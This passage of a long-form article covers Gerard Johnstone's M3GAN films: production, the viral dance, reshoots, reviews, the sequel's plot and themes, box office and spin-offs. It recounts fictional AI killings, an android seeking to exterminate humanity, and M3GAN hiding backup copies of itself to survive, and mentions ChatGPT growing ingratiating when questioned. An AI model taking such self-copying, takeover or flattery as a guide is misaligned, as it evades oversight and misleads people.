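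The animatronic took at least three people to operate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puppets, fake tears, a young dance phenom* (2023). Morot and Tse each controlled half of the face by remote, and a puppeteer stood behind it to turn the neck. The team programmed the mouth to match dialogue that the actor Kimberley Crossman had recorded in advance. If Johnstone wanted a line slower, a programmer had to go away and change it. The eyelids slid directly over the eyeballs, as human ones do, so the crew put in fake tears between takes, but a lid would still sometimes stick. Williams had to play long emotional scenes opposite the animatronic, and Johnstone didn't realise how hard she had found it until well after the shoot.

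The team had no time to test the doll beforehand. The puppeteers found that moving its limbs too much made it look less human, so Johnstone kept it still. He had in mind Bruce Lee's advice about economy of movement, and contrasted M3GAN with the Muppets, who move constantly to seem alive. A day before shooting, the team also discovered that the different versions of the doll didn't match. FIN Design and Effects, an Australian company, spent many hours blending them.

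Johnstone doubted that he would find a child who could move like a robot, fight, dance and carry a four- or five-page scene. The casting director found Donald almost immediately. Donald learned from two movement coaches to make small, unsettling gestures, such as standing slightly too close to people, and to become more human as the film went on. She also did stunts that the crew had expected to require rigging. Her mother sent Johnstone a video of her rising from the carpet without using her hands. She could also run on all fours, and she added a sideways prowl of her own, which Johnstone put in the film.

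Jenna Davis recorded M3GAN's voice later. Many people who auditioned tried to sound like a robot, but Johnstone wanted the voice to sound as human as possible. He also wanted an actor older than McGraw, so that M3GAN would seem like a cool big sister a family could buy.

### The dance

Late in the film, M3GAN finds David (Ronny Chieng) in a corridor at the toy company and dances towards him before killing him. Cooper had written a killing spree without dancing. Johnstone came up with the dance at three in the morning, thinking it would be funny if the soundtrack suddenly became real and M3GAN moved to it. In Rue Morgue's *Exclusive comments*, he linked the idea to the musical montage that often leads into a film's last act.

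He then had to find a reason for the dance, and said he "shoe-horned" one in. M3GAN needs to reach the blade of a paper guillotine before David realises what the doll intends to do. An ordinary attack would make him run, but the dance confuses him while bringing M3GAN closer to the blade, so it is both funny and suspenseful. Cooper thought it made the death even more uncomfortable.

Johnstone had written the dance scene into the script before he cast Donald. He asked her dance teacher, Kylie Norris, for a dance that would distract David, fit the disco song "Walk the Night" by the Skatt Bros. and reach certain points at certain moments in the music. Choosing the song beforehand mattered because the steps would have looked clumsy if it were later replaced by one with a different beat.

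Johnstone pictured M3GAN's dance as a shuffle from the American music programme *Soul Train* with a little Shirley Temple. Norris and Donald came up with about six dances, all much stranger than that, and he took the best moments from each. He didn't know why M3GAN would wave its arms or press a hand to the wall with one leg in the air, but he was intrigued enough not to object. He worried that the no-hands cartwheel was too much but kept it. Donald performed four takes and stared at Chieng through all the spins and flips without Johnstone having to ask.

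Universal put a lot of the dance in the first trailer, released in October 2022, and replaced the disco track with a Taylor Swift song. Johnstone objected because he had wanted the scene to be a surprise, according to GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN director wanted the viral dance scene in the trailer to be a surprise*, and he thought the trailer gave away too much in general. The studio ignored him, and he was soon glad it had. People copied the dance all over TikTok, where posts tagged with the film's name had 964 million views by the time /Film published *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone Didn't Originally Want The Viral Dance Number*. Johnstone found it ironic that a film warning about screens had become popular this way. He had been campaigning to film extra shots for the dance, but gave up once he saw how people responded to the trailer.

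### Pickups and the PG-13 version

Covid had left gaps in the footage, so the production filmed extra shots, called pickups, after the main shoot. Simon Raby replaced Peter McCaffrey as cinematographer for these and suggested a moment with a tablet pen near the end.

Some of the new work was done to lower the film's rating. Johnstone later said he had made an R-rated film, which Americans under 17 can see only with an adult, and that Universal then asked about PG-13, which lets children in but cautions parents. Cooper connected the change with the teenagers who loved the trailer. Johnstone didn't resist, and told West for a separate article on the reshoots that the film was already close to PG-13 and that one of his favourites, Sam Raimi's *Drag Me to Hell*, had the same rating.

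Johnstone thought the new versions of the scenes worked better because they relied on sound and suggestion. The audience doesn't see what M3GAN does to the neighbour's dog, and when Johnstone heard the revised soundtrack he told his sound designer that it was much worse than before. Cooper had written a "way gorier" film in which more people died, including some characters Wan asked her to spare. The rating does not seem to explain why fewer people die in the finished film, since DiscussingFilm found that the unrated version released later runs exactly as long as the PG-13 one, with slightly bloodier killings and more swearing.

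### Release and reception

*M3GAN* opened in the United States on 6 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Johnstone called the timing very fortunate. He said one of his consultants had worked on ChatGPT and had described programs that could hold the kind of conversation he was planning for M3GAN. Johnstone tried ChatGPT and thought it could produce a half-decent first draft of a film treatment. But when it wrote that "the mystery deepens" and he asked how, it couldn't explain, and its replies became more ingratiating. He found this absurd and unnerving, and sometimes felt that his film was no more absurd than real life.

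The film cost US$12 million and took US$30.4 million in its first American weekend, second to *Avatar: The Way of Water*. It made US$181.8 million worldwide. Gay audiences adopted M3GAN much as they had Jaquie Brown. Rotten Tomatoes counts 93% of 315 reviews as positive, slightly below *Housebound*'s score, though from seven times as many critics.

Many reviewers liked the satire. Rife, at RogerEbert.com, singled out a scene where a teacher greets two girls in the back of Gemma's car and jumps when one of them turns with a whirr. Rife considered this the sensible reaction, and thought advertising had to teach people to love such a thing. Seanor, in the magazine Strange Horizons, called the film a "smart and surprising" contribution to the debate about human-like AI.

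Critics complained mostly about the plot and the lack of fear. In *Digital Girl in an Analog World*, Pearce and Sorg (2023) admired Johnstone's slick compositions but called the story an entirely standard tale of a creation turning on its creator that anyone could predict from the trailer. The New York Times' critic wrote that Johnstone "wants to please, not rattle", and the critic for Bloody Disgusting thought the PG-13 rating weakened the killings. Johnstone has more or less conceded the complaint about the plot. In Gray's *M3GAN 2.0 director Gerard Johnstone on bettering sequels*, he calls it a very simple story whose direction the audience could guess, and compares it to a song that people still nod along to when they know where it is going.

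## M3GAN 2.0: writing and directing the sequel

Universal announced *M3GAN 2.0* in early 2023, within weeks of the first film's release, with Cooper again as the writer. Johnstone eventually wrote the screenplay himself, from a story he and Cooper devised together. He also directed the film and was an executive producer. The sequel opened on 27 June 2025 and was the first feature he had made from his own script since *Housebound*.

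### From a second robot to a script

Wan proposed a second robot that would be worse than M3GAN. According to Creative Screenwriting's *Megan Impossible*, Cooper developed this idea into AMELIA, an android built for the military, and Johnstone kept AMELIA but rebuilt nearly everything else. He already had part of a plot. In the first film, Kurt, the assistant to Gemma's boss, steals the company's secrets. Johnstone had wondered what would happen if the buyers came for M3GAN and were ready to kill Gemma to get it, and M3GAN had to defend Gemma and Cady. He told Gray that with only 20 minutes of the film left, he couldn't fit this in. In the sequel, a defence contractor has used the stolen technology to build AMELIA.

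The first draft was far too expensive to film. Horner (2025), in *M3GAN 2.0 with Gerard Johnstone*, lists some of what Johnstone removed, including small parts for the podcaster Joe Rogan and the rapper Snoop Dogg. In that draft, Cady had to fight her grandfather in a diner because a chip in his brain was controlling him, and AMELIA started a war by firing missiles into the Middle East. Traces of these ideas remain in the finished film, which has a brain implant, an opening scene on the Turkish-Iranian border, and a billionaire whose artificial chest muscles Johnstone modelled on Rogan's.

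Johnstone said the ideas came fairly quickly but were difficult to join into one story. He was also under pressure to finish while audiences still loved M3GAN. Universal first scheduled the film for January 2025, then moved it to May and finally to June. Allison Williams, now a producer as well as the star, helped him work out Gemma's motives. He shot the film in Auckland between July and September 2024.

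### The plot

Two years after the first film, Gemma is a well-known author who campaigns for government regulation of AI. Christian (Aristotle Athari), a cybersecurity expert, is her ally and more or less her boyfriend. During a secret American demonstration, AMELIA (Ivanna Sakhno) seems to become self-aware and stops taking orders. M3GAN has survived as a backup in Gemma's computerised house and offers to help in return for a new body. Gemma doesn't trust M3GAN, so she puts it in a small plastic toy robot instead.

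AMELIA kills Alton Appleton (Jemaine Clement), a technology billionaire, and gets into his company's systems. M3GAN works out that AMELIA wants to connect those systems to a rogue AI from the 1980s, which has been learning in isolation for decades on a motherboard in a vault. Gemma's team finally builds M3GAN a body, but AMELIA kidnaps Cady.

Christian then reveals that he has been controlling the android AMELIA all along and staged its rebellion and escape to frighten the governments of the G20 into removing AI from the world economy. When Gemma refuses to help, he has a chip implanted in her to control her, but M3GAN has hidden a copy of itself in the chip and helps her escape.

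Cady and Cole, Gemma's colleague, turn AMELIA against Christian. After heavy damage, AMELIA reboots, this time actually self-aware, then kills Christian and sets out to exterminate humanity. M3GAN holds AMELIA while Gemma sets off an electromagnetic pulse that destroys both machines. Gemma later tells Congress that the law should help people work with AI as well as restrain AI, and she finds another backup of M3GAN on her computer.

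### From horror to action

Johnstone reasoned that if a machine as advanced as M3GAN existed, every military would want it. He told Gray in *Director Gerard Johnstone on embracing a more ambitious tone for M3GAN 2.0* that once he accepted this, he saw that the sequel had to be more of an action film than a horror film. Its obvious model is *Terminator 2*, in which the killer robot of the first film comes back to protect people from a more advanced one. Johnstone also called it "Megan Impossible" for its spies and vault break-in. He privately found the opening on the border absurd, so he followed his rule from *Housebound* and played it straight.

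The change of genre let Johnstone draw on the kung fu films he grew up with. In *Gerard Johnstone on exploring AI, keeping things practical and more*, he told Gingold (2025) that he wanted the fights to match the best in current films. M3GAN trains on a wooden dummy in homage to Jackie Chan's *Rumble in the Bronx*.

M3GAN's change from killer to protector began with the audience. After the first film's premiere, people told Johnstone that they had been rooting for M3GAN, which nobody does for Freddy or Jason, the killers of older horror series. He had been careful never to let M3GAN do anything simply malicious. It can become a heroine without changing its objective because AMELIA threatens everybody, including Cady. BFI's review of *M3GAN 2.0* says that M3GAN will save the human race if that is best for Cady.

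The script gives M3GAN a change of heart: it apologizes, and Cady urges it to help because that is right, not because of its programming. This is hard to reconcile with Johnstone's comment to Creative Screenwriting that he didn't want M3GAN to become fully self-aware and that its programming still drove it. If M3GAN only followed its instructions, it has nothing to be sorry for. M3GAN also gives up less in its final sacrifice than it appears to, because it has an extra backup.

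Universal worried that M3GAN has no body until halfway through the film. Johnstone liked the part before then, because M3GAN could be a hologram or a voice trapped in a cute toy. Her new body has a better animatronic face than the old one, with lips that form every consonant. The puppet needed a lot of planning, whereas Jemaine Clement improvised so much that no two takes were alike, and Johnstone found it hard to decide how much to keep.

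Johnstone knew that people expected another song and another dance. The dance comes at a technology fair, where M3GAN gets in by posing as a human performer who is pretending to be a robot. The song comes during an argument over whether AI can do more than fake empathy. M3GAN tries to settle the argument by singing Kate Bush's "This Woman's Work", and Gemma begs it to stop before the chorus. Johnstone told Hot Press that he sent Bush a rough version of the scene, and that she agreed and asked only for a donation to charity. He turned down lines from producers and executives that he thought pandered to M3GAN's fans, though some of those lines appear in the trailer but not in the film.

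### Objectives, upbringing and regulation

People in technology welcomed Johnstone because the first film used terms they recognised. Before the sequel, he visited Google's campus and toured Silicon Valley with his technical consultant. He told the Motion Picture Association that many of the biggest names there don't know how to code and think mostly about the big picture. He remembered best their idea that AI is a projection of people's own hopes and fears, which led him to think of M3GAN as a machine following an objective, neither good nor bad. His irritation with moguls who want to be first with everything, but have already bought a bunker in case it goes wrong, inspired the character of Appleton, a vain man with implanted abdominal muscles.

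SlashFilm's *M3GAN 2.0's Deeper Meaning Is Going To Make A Lot Of People* connects the film with the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because nobody has taught it to value anything else, it eventually turns all matter, including people, into paperclips or machines that make them. On SlashFilm's reading, Gemma at least taught M3GAN to care about one person, whereas AMELIA's makers didn't teach it to care about anyone. The comparison suits the first film better than the second. M3GAN pursued a badly chosen goal too far, but AMELIA follows Christian's instructions for most of the sequel and disregards them when it finally acts for itself.

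"You don't train kids like dogs. You raise them," Johnstone told Creative Screenwriting, and he said the same was true of AI. He described AMELIA as what M3GAN could have become with a different upbringing. The twist weakens this idea too, because for most of the film AMELIA has no character that an upbringing could have formed.

Johnstone has described M3GAN both as a machine that simply pursues its objective and as one that needs raising, and he never quite chose between the two. On the first view, its maker should write a better objective. On the second, the maker has to teach it judgement by example over time, which is closer to what Cady attempts. Gemma is at fault either way, and she then tried to destroy M3GAN for doing as it was told.

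Johnstone was also interested in regulation, and told Gingold that it made sense for Gemma to become a spokeswoman for AI ethics after what she had been through. He told Hot Press that ideally there would be rules and some understanding of the technology before anyone released it, but countries were scrambling to be first, as in the nuclear arms race. The film's villain, Christian, also campaigns for regulation, but his real aim is to get rid of AI altogether, and he commits murder and fakes a robot uprising to achieve it. Gemma wants regulation at both the beginning and the end of the film. Johnstone had compared the public fear of AI after ChatGPT appeared to the Satanic Panic, the American scare of the 1980s over imaginary devil-worshippers, and Christian deliberately creates such a panic.

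The film answers Christian's argument about politics less convincingly. He believes Congress acts only when a disaster forces it to, so he creates one. Gemma had been campaigning for some time before the disaster. She testifies at the end with evidence from the vault, after an android has tried to wipe out humanity, so she never gets a chance to prove him wrong.

Johnstone also worried about AI's effect on work. "How do we stop ourselves from creating a useless class?" he asked in Gray's interview, meaning people with nothing left to do because AI can do everything. That same month he told Hot Press that AI was an amazing tool, and that if it saved him five hours of research he could spend them with his children. The production of *M3GAN 2.0* nevertheless had a strict policy against using AI. Johnstone admitted he was tempted when he needed something quickly, but he supported the ban.

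These remarks don't contradict one another, since a person can find a tool useful and still keep it off a film set. But a tool that does five hours of research for a busy writer-director also takes a day's pay from a researcher he might have hired, and Johnstone didn't say how he would weigh the two. He told Gray that he didn't know the answers and wanted people to think harder about the future their children would live in.

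In their paper *M3GAN 2.0*, the ethicists Williams, Kearns and Owens treat the film as a case study in two principles of medical ethics, doing good and avoiding harm. They cite the scene where Gemma's team discusses the risks of giving M3GAN a body and builds in limits on the harm it can do. They argue that such films make AI policy easier for the public to discuss, and that lawmakers should find out what the public thinks, but they give no evidence about what audiences took from this one. They also describe the threat as an AI takeover and leave out Christian, the man behind it for most of the film.

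### Box office and reviews

*M3GAN 2.0* took US$10.2 million in its first American weekend, a third of the first film's opening, and finished fifth. Its worldwide total was about US$39 million, a little over a fifth of its predecessor's. Most reports put the budget at between US$15 million and US$25 million. A review published by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, says the producers tripled the first film's US$12 million budget, but gives no source. Even on the lower figures, the film probably lost money in cinemas, because they keep a large share of ticket sales and Universal also had to pay for marketing.

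Rotten Tomatoes counts 57% of the sequel's 244 reviews as positive, against 93% for *M3GAN*. The BFI's critic found it less personal than the first film but just as funny, and The Independent's critic enjoyed never knowing which genre Johnstone would turn to next. Others found this exhausting. KQED's critic complained of a "horribly convoluted plot" and listed wingsuits, exosuits, neural implants, a supercar chase and a countdown clock. The Irish Times gave the film one star out of five. Even the BFI's critic, who liked the film, called the story slightly too complex, so the complaint about the plot is the most credible. Johnstone had told the Motion Picture Association that he wanted to pack in as much as he could. He also said he reads his bad reviews and tends to agree with them.

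Blum explained the film's failure in The Ringer's *Jason Blum Opens Up About the ‘M3GAN 2.0’ Flop, the Blumhouse Slump* (2025), a podcast interview published four days after the film opened. According to TheWrap's *Jason Blum Gets Candid on Why He Thinks ‘M3GAN 2.0’ Failed*, he thought the producers had changed too much, chosen the wrong season and rushed. He said they had treated M3GAN like Superman, a character they could put into any genre and turn from bad to good, when people wanted M3GAN as it was. He took the blame for the schedule, saying Johnstone could solve almost any problem but "needs time". He also thought there were too many horror films in cinemas that year.

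The forecasts help separate these reasons. According to Film Stories' *M3GAN 2.0*, Blum recalled that ten weeks before release the studio expected an opening of US$45 million, then 35 million, then 30 million, and about 20 million by the Thursday before the film opened. A rushed script can't explain most of that fall, which came before the public could see the film or read many reviews. The trailers had already shown an action film with a friendly M3GAN, and it was due to open against *F1*, a racing film with Brad Pitt. Haste better explains the mixed reviews, which may have contributed to the last drop, from 20 million to 10 million.

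*The 'M3GAN 2.0' Meltdown Mystery* (2025), by the entertainment data company Luminate, suggests another cause. A studio usually wants the first film to be easy to find before a sequel opens, but *M3GAN* had moved from Peacock, which had 41 million subscribers, to Starz, which had 13 million streaming subscribers in the United States and Canada. Luminate found that average viewing fell from 621,000 minutes a day on Peacock to 19,000 on Starz. Part of that drop must be because many people had already seen the film. The sequel may have lost some new viewers because of the smaller service, but that doesn't explain why people who had loved *M3GAN* stayed away.

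Many people watched the sequel once it cost them nothing extra. It reached Peacock in late September 2025, and GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN 2.0 may have bombed theatrically* (2025) reports that Americans watched 115 million minutes of it in the first week of October, more than of any other horror film. That equals just under a million complete viewings of a two-hour film. Moore (2025), in *‘Megan 2.0’ Will Unexpectedly Touch Down on Netflix US In January 2026*, reported that it would move to Netflix on 26 January 2026. Five days after that date, it was the most popular film on the American service, according to Tom's Guide's *Netflix top 10 movies* (2026), whose writer had defended it since the summer as "Terminator 2" in drag. Best of Netflix's *The 10 most popular movies on Netflix this week* (2026) ranks it sixth worldwide that week, with 5 million views.

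### Soulm8te and Monster High

In June 2025 Johnstone told Hot Press that there would "definitely" be another M3GAN film, but that he felt married to the character after so many years and needed a break. No third film has followed. The failure of *M3GAN 2.0* also hurt *Soulm8te*, a spin-off on which Johnstone is an executive producer but not the writer or director. The Irish film-maker Kate Dolan directed it, an erotic thriller about a widower who tests a companion android. She had finished shooting in Dublin by November 2024, well before the sequel opened.

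Universal had planned to release *Soulm8te* in American cinemas in January 2026. *How 'SOULM8TE' Director Kate Dolan Rescued Her 'M3GAN' Spinoff From Studio Purgatory* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the studio lost confidence after *M3GAN 2.0*, paused the film in post-production and withdrew it from the schedule, leaving Dolan to wait for months without knowing whether anyone would see it. Universal released it directly to digital services on 1 August 2026, the day after its premiere at a Dublin festival. Of the 17 reviews that Rotten Tomatoes collected, 39% were positive.

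In early June 2025, three weeks before the sequel opened, Universal and the toy company Mattel hired Johnstone to direct a live-action *Monster High*, according to TheWrap's *‘M3GAN’ Director Gerard Johnstone to Adapt Mattel’s ‘Monster High’ Dolls*. The fashion dolls, which Mattel launched in 2010, are the school-age children of famous monsters, with names such as Frankie Stein and Draculaura. JoBlo's *Monster High live-action movie to be directed by M3GAN’s Gerard Johnstone* reports that he sees no point in making the film unless it can be subversive and unexpected. He is not writing it, at least for now. In the latest news of the project, Nerdist's *MONSTER HIGH Live-Action Movie Moves Foward and Finds Script Writers* (2026) names Hannah Hafey and Kaitlin Smith, hired in January 2026, as the screenwriters. The Hollywood Reporter announced in February 2026 that Johnstone had signed with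 the American talent agency UTA.
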